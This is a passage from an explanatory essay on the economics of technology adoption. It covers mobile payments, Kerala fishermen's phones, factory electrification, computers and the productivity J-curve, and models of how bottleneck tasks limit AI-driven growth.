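A person who earns $2,000 would never have got a card but switches to M-Pesa as soon as it arrives, while a person who earns $20,000 already has a card and keeps using it. M-Pesa works equally well for both. The richer person would save more by switching to it from cash, but has already replaced cash with the card.

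Han and Wang tested this against data from 94 countries in 2017. Card ownership rises steadily with income, while mobile payment use shows no overall relationship with it. But among countries where at least 10% of adults use mobile payments, use rises with income up to about $1,900 per person, falls until about $30,000, and then rises again as more people find it worthwhile to add mobile payments to their cards.

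This pattern fits the theory, but income explains only a small part of the differences between countries. The researchers acknowledge that their model does not explain why Kenya and China are so far ahead of the United States. M-Pesa was especially useful to Kenyans in cities who sent money to relatives in the countryside, and Chinese technology companies promoted mobile payments partly to sell loans.

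The tiny saving for card users is also uncertain. The costs of cash and cards come from a European study, but Han and Wang estimated the cost of paying by phone by choosing the value that best matched how many people paid that way, rather than by measuring it. That estimate's margin of error is many times larger than the 50-cent saving. If mobile payments cost 1.3% of spending instead of 1.395%, a card user would need an income of only about $3,900 to switch, so nearly every card user in a rich country would. The model shows how having good cards could slow the spread of mobile payments, but it is weak evidence that cards and mobile payments cost almost the same.

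If the estimates are roughly right, Americans lost little by adopting mobile payments slowly. In the model, all present and future savings are worth about $51 per person in a country as rich as the United States, or 0.1% of a year's income. The gain peaks at about $125, or 6% of a year's income, where income is around $2,100. In the poorest countries it falls to about $14, because many people spend too little for the savings to cover the cost of joining. Railways likewise added less in Britain, which had canals, than in Mexico.

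These figures use the same costs for every country and leave out wider benefits such as access to loans. Mobile money has also kept spreading since 2017. In the World Bank's Global Findex survey, 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa had a mobile money account in 2024, up from 27% in 2021.

### Selling fish without knowing the price

On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen arrived at the beach market in Badagara, in Kerala, India, and found no buyers left. They threw their sardines into the sea. At two other markets within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave without fish, and sardines cost nearly 10 rupees a kilogram. Jensen calculates in *The Digital Provide* (2007) that an average boat lost up to 3,400 rupees, about $94, by going to Badagara instead of one of those markets.

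Fishermen at sea could not check prices elsewhere. Most markets were open only from 5 to 8 in the morning, so a boat could rarely visit more than one. There was almost no way to store fish, and poor roads made it expensive to move them between towns. So nearly everyone sold in the nearest market, whatever the price.

Mobile phones reached three parts of the coast at different times, in January 1997, July 1998 and May 2000. Signals carried 20–25 kilometres out to sea, far enough for most fishing boats. Jensen surveyed 300 fishing crews in 15 markets every week from September 1996 to May 2001. When one area got phones, the others showed what would probably have happened there without them, because a change in the weather or the price of fuel would have affected all three.

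| | Before phones | After phones |
|---|---|---|
| Crews selling outside their local area | 0% | 30–42% |
| Gap between highest and lowest price in an area | 7–8 rupees a kilogram | 1–3 rupees |
| Crews unable to sell their catch | 4–8% | 0% |

Prices changed within weeks of phone service starting in each area, but changed little in areas still waiting for it. Fishermen called several buyers before choosing where to land. The catch did not grow, so the gains came from selling the same fish in better places.

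Profits rose by about 133 rupees a day per crew, or 9%, after the cost of phones and extra fuel. Crews with phones gained 184 rupees a day, enough to pay for a handset in less than two months. Crews without phones gained 97 rupees, because boats with phones took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large. A study that counted only phone buyers' gains would have left out this benefit to other crews.

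Shoppers gained much less. The retail price of sardines fell by just under 4%, and consumer surplus from sardines rose by 6%. That was worth about 4 rupees per person a month, or 0.6% of average spending. Even a technology with no close substitute can have a small effect on household budgets if it improves the supply of only one cheap product. But Kerala's phones had many other uses, and the study did not estimate their value.

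The sudden changes at three different dates are strong evidence that phones mattered, although Jensen could not fully rule out that phones worked partly by changing how buyers and sellers colluded over prices. Critics have disputed the study's methods and its account of how fishermen used phones, and some other research has reached contradictory conclusions. The results are therefore a better guide to the effects of phones in this part of Kerala than to their effects in general. Fish spoil within hours, so a fisherman who misses a buyer usually loses his catch, while a farmer with a sack of grain can wait for a better price.

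Phones may also have helped people who never sold fish. A World Bank blog post describes a later study of Kerala's boatbuilders that used the same phone launches. The best boats lasted three or four years longer than the worst, but the most expensive cost only 15% more than the cheapest. Once fishermen began selling in other towns, they could learn about better builders there. The study examined how this affected the size and productivity of boatbuilding firms, which fish prices don't measure.

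Kerala later improved its roads, and wholesalers began to move more fish between markets by land, often more cheaply than boats could. This replaced some of the course changes at sea that phones had made possible. But wholesalers still needed to know which towns were short of fish, so better roads also gave them another reason to call.

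## Electric motors, computers and AI that waited for other investments

Once phone companies had put up towers in Kerala, a fisherman needed only a handset, and prices changed within weeks. Electric motors took much longer to make a large difference. American factories began using them in about 1883, but the largest gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after manufacturers built factories designed for them. Paul David, the economic historian who studied reapers, drew attention to this delay in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is a machine that generates electricity). Computers seemed to be doing little for productivity at the time, and David suggested that they might be going through a similar delay.

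### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. As Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires*, the engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these shafts to shorter ones, and more belts connected the shorter shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth across the building.

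At first, manufacturers replaced only the engine. In 1895, one electric motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts and belts. The motor let the mill use cheap power from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor stayed the same.

In the 1890s some factories began to use several motors, each driving a group of machines through its own short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43. A department could run its machines without running the rest of the factory, which typically reduced coal use by 20–25%. But fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving was less than 1% of the total cost.

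The last step was to put a motor on each machine. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but driving machines in groups remained common until after the First World War. Without overhead shafts, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, install cranes above them, and move one without stopping the others. Factories could also be single-storey with lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support the shafts.

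These changes were worth far more than the coal saved. In 1901, the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20–30% with the same machines, floor space and number of workers. These figures may be too high, because Crocker had co-founded an electric motor company and satisfied customers were probably the most likely to report their results. But even a 5% gain in output would have been worth several times the fuel saving. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said that electric drive would have been worth installing even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

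### Why manufacturers waited

Devine's figures show how late the gains came. In the table, 100 is the level of productivity in 1879.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929, factories increased their output by 64% with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

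Much of the delay in adopting electric motors has been attributed to old factories that still worked. Suppose a new factory designed for electric motors would cost $150,000 to build and save its owner $12,000 a year. If interest and wear come to 10% of the building cost, or $15,000 a year, an owner with a sound old factory would lose $3,000 a year by replacing it. But once the old factory wears out, the owner has to pay for a new building anyway. If a factory with shafts would also cost $150,000, the electric design saves the full $12,000 a year. As with the reaper, whether the technology is a good investment depends on the owner's circumstances.

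Manufacturers also needed cheap electricity. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), its inflation-adjusted price fell by only 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year in 1912–20. Power companies lowered prices by building large power stations and connecting them across whole regions. David and Wright note that the companies could do this partly because political changes freed them from regulation by individual towns.

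David and Wright think electrification and a change in the labour market together caused the productivity surge of the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s an hour of factory work cost 50–70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. Ford's production line was also spreading at the time.

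There is good evidence that electrification played a large part in speeding up productivity growth in manufacturing. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, and output per unit of capital rose more in industries that electrified more. But nobody has measured how much of the speedup would have happened with steam. Manufacturers without electric motors would still have faced higher wages, and would have looked for other ways to rearrange their factories.

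### Computers and the missing productivity

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. American firms had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour grew only 0.83% a year in 1988–96, compared with about 3% in 1950–72.

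David thought it was too early to be disappointed. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990. By this measure, computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electrification had through factories at the start of the century. A new method usually spreads slowly at first, fastest when about half of production uses it, and slowly again at the end. If it cuts costs by the same percentage wherever firms adopt it, productivity also grows fastest at around the halfway point or a little later. Factories passed the halfway point of electrification in the 1920s.

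David warned against using the comparison to predict whether or when computers would raise productivity. The resemblance between the two sets of figures might be a coincidence. Computers were also still a small part of the economy, which *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) lists as a common explanation for the paradox.

David reports that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times as much as buying it, because the business also paid for support, maintenance and the time staff spent learning new software. Faster chips did little to reduce these costs. A secretary with a new computer could produce a better-looking letter but might take just as long to write it.

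### Cheap computers or reorganised firms?

*Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) argues that as computers became cheaper, firms used more of them and less of other things. Suppose an insurance office employs ten clerks at $40,000 a year each, and together they process 10,000 claims a year. The office replaces four of them with computers that cost $160,000 a year in total. Each remaining clerk now processes 1,667 claims instead of 1,000, so labour productivity rises by two-thirds. But the office still spends the same amount to process the same number of claims, so its total factor productivity (TFP) has not changed.

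If the price of the computers then falls by half, the office saves $80,000 a year. Growth accounting credits this gain to the companies that learned to make computers more cheaply, since the insurance office is buying the same computing power for less.

The data fit this account quite well. Computer prices fell by 15% a year in 1990–95 and by 28% a year in 1995–98. Labour productivity growth rose by one percentage point between the two periods, to 2.4% a year. Jorgenson and Stiroh attribute 0.49 points of the increase to more equipment and other capital per hour of work and 0.63 points to faster TFP growth, while slower improvement in workers' skills subtracted 0.12. Much of the TFP growth was in industries that made computers, chips and similar products. Finance and other services bought a great deal of this equipment, but their productivity grew slowly. Jorgenson and Stiroh grant that this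 may partly be because the output of banks and insurers is hard to measure.

In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) argue that the largest gains come when firms reorganise around their computers. They describe a medical products manufacturer, which they call MacroMed, that wanted to make a greater variety of products and bought computer-controlled machines that could switch quickly between them. But the workers had learned on the old machines that switching wasted time, so they kept making long runs of the same product. The new machines' flexibility allowed workers to run them much like the old ones, and unfinished goods piled up. The company eventually started again at a new site with young workers who had little experience of the old methods. This worked so well that managers had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

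Baxter, a hospital supplier, got its first savings more easily. Its sales staff had been writing out orders by hand, which cost $25–35 per order, and a large hospital could place 50,000 orders a year. An electronic ordering system cost $30 million to set up and about $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10–15 million a year. Once Baxter could see what hospitals had in stock, it also began to design their stockrooms and refill them automatically. Managers believed the extra sales were worth more than the savings on paperwork.

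A larger study suggests that these examples are not unusual. In *Computing Productivity* (2004), Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, firms that bought more computers raised their output about as much as expected from any ordinary investment. Over five to seven years, computers' contribution to output was up to five times as large, probably because firms take years to reorganise.

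The study does not prove that the computers caused the later growth. Well-run firms may buy more computers and also grow faster for other reasons. Errors in the data may also hide more of the effect over one year than over seven, because real changes in a firm's computers are smaller over one year. Part of the larger return is also a return on spending on training and reorganisation. David notes that most of the apparently excessive return on computers disappears when researchers account for both.

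The two explanations are therefore compatible. An insurance office can first replace clerks with computers that save it no money, and later change how it handles claims. In Jorgenson and Stiroh's method, the later change would appear as a rise in the insurance industry's TFP, but they found little sign of one by 1998.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also have missed some of what computer users produced. When employees spend a year redesigning how a company works, the statistics count their wages as a cost but do not count the new design as output.

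Suppose a parcel carrier normally spends $10 million a year on workers and equipment and makes deliveries worth $10 million. For one year, it assigns a tenth of these resources to a new computerised routing system, so deliveries fall to $9 million. The system is worth the $1 million it cost. In its first year of use, it raises deliveries to $10.2 million. The extra $200,000 just covers an ordinary return on the investment and the year's decline in the system's value.

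| | Deliveries | New system built | Official productivity | Productivity with the system counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | None | 100 | 100 |
| Year of redesign | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| Following year | $10.2 million | None | 102 | 100 |

The official figure falls by 10% and then rises above its old level. The true figure does not change, because the carrier also produces a system worth $1 million in the redesign year and uses $200,000 worth of it in the following year. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) call this pattern *The Productivity J-Curve* because a graph of the official figure dips and then climbs like a J. If deliveries had risen to $10.5 million, the official gain would have been 5% and the true gain about 3%.

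The J-curve therefore does not mean that every dip in productivity leads to a boom. The carrier's productivity in the table dips and recovers without the carrier gaining anything, and if the routing system had failed, productivity would have dipped without recovering.

After counting unmeasured investment connected with research, software and computers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. The gap was still growing, so the new investment missing from the statistics probably still outweighed the returns on earlier unmeasured investment, which the statistics wrongly count as productivity growth. The effect was largest for software. The estimates rely partly on companies' share prices, which should reflect assets missing from their accounts. If shares are overpriced, the estimates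 will include investment that never took place.

### What happened after 1995

Total factor productivity in the American economy grew by 0.34% a year in 1973–95 and by 0.99% a year in 1995–98. The acceleration shows that computers could eventually have a visible effect on the whole economy, but it only partly supports David's comparison with electric motors. Jorgenson (2001) found that industries producing computers and related technology accounted for about half of the acceleration. That half came from making better computers and would have happened even if no customer had reorganised.

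The other half came from the rest of the economy, where reorganisation may have played a part. The firms Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied already showed larger long-run gains before 1995, so the late-1990s boom does not fully explain those gains. But some of the wider growth could have come from the boom or changes unrelated to computers. The evidence from the 1920s is stronger because productivity rose quickly in almost every industry that used electric motors.

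In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) report that nearly all measured total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing since 1987 came from a few computer-related industries. They think official figures miss many improvements in quality, and that the true growth rate for durable goods, such as cars and appliances, was 1.7 percentage points higher. Even if they are right, much of the improvement may be in the products themselves, so the higher growth rate is weak evidence that computers helped factories to reorganise.

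### AI in firms that have not reorganised

In the Census Bureau's regular business survey, 3.7% of American firms said they used AI to produce goods or services in autumn 2023, and 9.7% said so in August 2025. These figures measure how many firms have started to use AI, but not how much those firms have changed. A similar survey in 1895 would have counted the Taftville mill as electrified, regardless of how much electricity had changed the way it worked.

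In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a collection of papers from a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a model of what might happen when firms gain access to AI that can solve very hard problems. Firms underuse it at first because they have arranged their work so that it rarely requires solving such problems. A factory that makes one standard product, for example, has little use for a brilliant designer. The gains grow as managers change what the firm tries to do. The model is theoretical, but MacroMed's workers made much the same mistake with their new machines.

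AI also needs data centres and electricity, much as motors needed power stations. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that American purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Existing data centres were heavily used, so a shortage of customers was not holding AI back. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, if prices and rates of use stayed the same, services from the new centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them had. But the equipment has a short life, so AI companies will have to keep replacing it.

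The supply of electricity may be harder to expand than the supply of computers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7–12% by 2028. A company can order more chips within months, but new power plants and transmission lines often take years to build. If power is short, a better AI model may replace an older one in the same data centres without greatly increasing the total work AI can do.

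### Permission to drive and prescribe

Some uses of AI cannot grow until a government allows them. Waymo's driverless taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026, reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Yet on 11 November 2026 California barred the taxis from freeways, after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, although it said nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided.

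California's decision may have been reasonable despite the crash record. An average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how a car behaves at a closed freeway, where a rare mistake could kill several people. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of the problems, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

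The ban still reduces the technology's benefit. Suppose a trip to the airport takes 25 minutes by freeway and 50 minutes on city streets. Many passengers will choose a human driver who can use the freeway, and so won't benefit from Waymo's lower crash rate. The ban doesn't slow short trips within a city, where the freeway would save no time. In mid-November Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

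Utah has taken a more gradual approach to AI that prescribes medicine. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the conditions in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

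If an acne appointment takes a doctor ten minutes and checking the AI's decision takes three, the AI saves seven minutes per patient while the doctor checks every decision. When the doctor checks only one patient in 20, checking takes an average of nine seconds per patient, and the AI saves almost the whole ten minutes, even if it hasn't improved. The early checks are an investment in finding out whether the AI is safe. A company that skipped them might save more time but would also expose more patients to any mistakes.

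### How quickly AI could spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably transform the economy over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a better AI method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Progress can be very fast at the first stage and slow at the last. They use factory electrification as a precedent.

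They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because advance tests do not show everything that can go wrong. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Organisations therefore have to learn from real use, which they cannot safely do much faster than the evidence comes in.

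Laws and bargaining can cause further delay. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay from about 2023, points out that London still employs well-paid Underground drivers decades after engineers developed the technology to replace some or all of their work. The essay's doubts about technical progress, such as its suggestion that AI might soon run short of data and affordable computing power, have held up poorly. Its point about London does not depend on them, since the trains could have run with less human help long before modern AI.

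A reasonable reply is that most users of AI need far less new equipment than a factory did. Each manufacturer had to rebuild its own factory to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas office workers already have computers and internet connections. Millions of them can also share the same data centres. That helps explain how 115 million American adults were using AI tools by March 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared.

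AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. An AI agent can write software that connects it to a company's records, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions. If the cost of writing software and training staff caused much of the delay with computers, the delay could be considerably shorter with AI.

The comparison with electric motors may also understate what firms can gain before they reorganise. Replacing a steam engine saved little because power was probably only about a twentieth of a factory's costs. Wages are often more than half of an office's costs, so an AI that could do an existing employee's job at a much lower price would save a great deal, even if the firm changed nothing else.

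This reply is strongest for work that people already do on computers, in firms whose managers are free to change it. AI could help Waymo's engineers find out why a car drove into a closed freeway, but California would still have to decide when to let the cars back on. A faster AI also can't do much to speed up Utah's pilot, because doctors first have to review the AI's decisions for 500 real patients.

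## How tasks that stay expensive limit the gain from computing and AI

A technology may beat every substitute, and have all the equipment and permission it needs, and still speed up only its own task. The gain to the whole economy then depends on how much people spend on that task, as it did with the parcel carriers. The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that the same rule holds in a competitive economy of any complexity:

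rise in output = task's share of spending × rise in the task's productivity

Economists call this *Hulten's theorem*. It assumes that firms already produce the right amounts, so it leaves out the extra gains that Hornbeck and Rotemberg attribute to railroads. It is also exact only for small changes. A 1% improvement in a task that takes 20% of spending raises output by 0.2%, but a large improvement may change that share. If the share falls, each further 1% improvement raises output by less.

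### What happens when a task becomes free

How the share changes depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At one, each doubling of a task raises output by the same percentage, however many doublings came before. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, so every task is essential. If output and the amount of each task are measured relative to today's, their production function is:

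output = [sum over all tasks of (spending share × amount^((σ−1)/σ))]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this becomes much simpler:

1 ÷ output = sum over all tasks of (spending share ÷ amount)

Suppose paperwork takes 20% of spending, and AI lets firms do more and more of it at no extra cost while every other task stays the same.

| Paperwork done | Total output | Paperwork's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
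| Today's amount | 100 | 20% |
| 2 times as much | 111 | 11% |
| 4 times as much | 118 | 6% |
| 8 times as much | 121 | 3% |
| Unlimited | 125 | 0% |

The first doubling raises output by 11% and the third by only 3%. With unlimited paperwork, the paperwork term in the sum is zero and only the other 80% remains, so output is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 times what it was. When σ is 0.5, making a task free multiplies output by 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the task's original share of spending. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so free software would make the country about 2% richer. If a task that accounted for 50% of spending became free, output would double.

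For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti derive this formula:

new output ÷ old output = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows how much output would rise.

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 20% | 6% | 10% | 25% | 95% |
| 33% (half of all wages) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

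Jones and Tonetti use the third row for AI that does all *cognitive tasks*, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. They assume these tasks account for half of all wages, or a third of GDP. Conversable Economist reports that Jones, in his published article, considers AI that replaces half of all inputs and puts the gain at 19%. The formula gives the same figure at an elasticity of 0.2.

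These figures leave out the gain from moving people who did the free task to other work. If paperwork becomes free and all the workers and equipment it used move to the other tasks, those tasks get 25% more of both. Output then rises by 25% twice, or 56% in all. Free software would add about 4% instead of 2%, and a free half of the economy would multiply output by four instead of two. This assumes that programmers would be equally good as nurses or electricians, so the true gain probably lies between the two figures. Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future do let workers move between tasks.

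A one-time gain can also raise growth substantially while it lasts. If AI took ten years to make cognitive tasks free and output rose by 50% as a result, annual growth would be about four percentage points higher over that decade. Growth would then slow unless AI took over more tasks.

### Why computers remained a small expense

Jones and Tonetti find that American businesses' spending on computing supports a low elasticity. The share of business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use far more computing than before, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown. For example, a company that buys ten times as much computing after a 95% price cut spends half as much on it.

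Two opposing forces produce this result. When computers get cheaper at the tasks they already do, their share of spending falls, as paperwork's does in the table. When firms give computers new tasks, that share rises. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 99% fall in price alone would cut a small spending share by about nine-tenths. Computer prices have fallen much further than that, so without new tasks, computers would now account for almost no spending.

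The income share is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. It could also change slowly if the elasticity were just below one and there were few new tasks. To tell these explanations apart, economists need to know how many tasks machines have taken over.

### Growth since 1950 without new automation

No official statistics record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI system that searches for sources and writes reports, instead of hiring research assistants to search the historical literature. They asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks, such as engine assembly in car making, for each industry they studied and to judge how far firms had automated each task in each decade. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in American private business as a whole in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over roughly 2% of the remaining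 human tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti combined these judgements with official data on output, wages and capital. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Machines accounted for 35% of costs on average, so their faster improvement added about 1.3 points a year (35% × 3.6) to business TFP growth. This is slightly more than the total growth in business TFP, which was 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023.

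They then asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken on no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become so cheap at their old tasks that their share of costs would have fallen almost to zero, instead of reaching 42%. Their rapid improvement would then have added little to overall productivity. In the March 2026 version of the paper, this scenario removes 87% of TFP growth. The result is consistent with their finding that switching at equal cost adds nothing, because the gain comes from the machine's faster improvement after the switch.

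The 87% depends on some uncertain choices. It assumes an elasticity of 0.3, and falls to 57% at 0.1. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) used 0.5 and got 134%, which would mean that TFP had fallen since 1950. The AI system's judgements matter even more. If firms actually automated tasks at half the rate it reported, the estimate of how much faster machines improved drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. The paper gives no figure for lost growth in that case. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times.

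The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly if nobody could use them for new tasks. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. With fewer uses for better machines, companies might have spent less on developing them, or put more effort into helping people work faster. The 87% is better read as a measure of how much growth depended on automating new tasks than as a prediction of what a ban on new automation would have done.

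### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of the future in which better machines raise output, higher output pays for more research, and research improves the machines further. They ran it with two rates of improvement.

In one simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

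The other simulation assumes that machines across the whole economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This happens because machines can eventually do every task, including making more machines, so a shortage of workers no longer limits output. A real economy would presumably run into some other limit first. The simulation also starts too fast, with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the usual American rate.

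Whether machines ever take over the last few tasks greatly affects long-run growth. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. But in the slower simulation, this path looks the same for 75 years as one in which machines eventually do everything. We might therefore learn little about long-run growth from growth figures for the next few decades.

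In a May 2026 talk, Jones presented revised results. Growth in the faster simulation now reaches 13% in 2040, while incomes in the slower one are 15% above trend in 2060, little changed from before. Both simulations extend decades ahead, whereas *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030.

### How good is the evidence for a low elasticity?

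Most estimates come from studies of how firms choose between equipment and workers. When wages rise, firms use more machinery, and the size of the change shows how easily one replaces the other. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of this research that found an average elasticity of 0.3, and newer studies that found values from 0.4 to 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower still, because firms also respond to higher wages by giving machines more tasks, which makes equipment and workers look easier to exchange than they would if the division of tasks stayed fixed.

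This is good evidence that the elasticity was below one for past machines and workers, but it tells us less about AI. In 2025 the researcher Matthew Barnett tried a more direct approach, using work that people can do remotely as a stand-in for work that AI could automate. The pandemic suddenly moved many tasks online, which gave some idea of how well remote work could replace work in person. *Comment on Barnett 2025*, a critique of the theory and data, gives Barnett's suggested range as 0.5 to 10. If the remote workforce grew a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold at an elasticity of 10. At 0.5, it would rise only 1.5- to 3-fold, depending on how many workers moved to other tasks.

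The upper end of that range is hard to believe for such a large change. The pandemic showed that video calls can replace many meetings, but not that a thousand times as many people on video calls could make up for a shortage of electricians. The first remote workers may replace in-person work quite easily and later ones hardly at all, so an elasticity measured today may be much too high for an economy with vastly more AI.

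The lower values for the elasticity between tasks are uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in January and 0.3 in March, and a later version apparently uses 0.2. With these values, making all cognitive tasks free raises output by 50%, 19% and 11%, respectively. Studies of equipment and workers can't show which value is right, because they give only an upper limit. The evidence that weak links exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular forecast based on them.

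### Working around the slow task

Firms can respond to a slow task by giving it more attention. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because a rubber seal called an O-ring had become brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer later used the accident as a model for production in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026) includes the abstract of a paper that applies this idea to jobs. In the paper's model, the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the individual tasks, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others.

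Suppose a job has two tasks. The quality of each is the fraction of the day the worker spends on it, and the result is the product of the two qualities. Half a day on each gives a result of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A machine then takes over one task at a quality of 0.5, the same as the worker achieved. The worker can now spend the whole day on the other task, which doubles the result to 0.5 (0.5 × 1). An estimate based only on the automated task would miss this gain.

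Jones thinks something like this happened to radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of the job, so AI that helps with it can make the rest of a radiologist's time more valuable. Other changes, such as growing demand for scans, may also have contributed.

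A more effective way around the limit is to stop needing the slow task, which may have substitutes of its own. Electric motors, for example, allowed factory layouts that removed much of the carrying between machines. Cinema let one performance reach millions of people, even though live acting got no faster.

Jones and Tonetti cannot directly measure savings from tasks that firms have eliminated, because they told the AI system to list only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. Their best defence is that these savings would still appear in the official productivity figures. After subtracting the effect of faster-improving machines, they find that all other sources of TFP growth in American business, including people getting better at their tasks, contributed at most −0.1% a year.

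*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests that machines may help people with the bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them. The model leaves out this possibility, since a person and a machine never do a task together in it. But the same estimate is evidence against a large effect of this kind. If computers had made people much faster at the work they kept, we would expect the growth not explained by automation to be well above zero. This evidence depends on the accuracy of the AI system's judgements. If firms automated at half the rate it reported, other sources could have added up to 1.1% a year, nearly all of the growth, and both eliminated tasks and better-equipped workers could have contributed substantially.

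Redesign may also make the gains arrive unevenly. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, considers groups of tasks in which doing one makes a worker better at the others. For example, a lawyer who reads all the documents in a case may argue it better in court. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little, because workers keep doing them to stay good at the rest. Automating the remaining tasks adds more. Small gains today therefore don't rule out large ones later, although firms may have to wait until the hardest tasks in each group can be automated.

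### Research aimed at the bottlenecks

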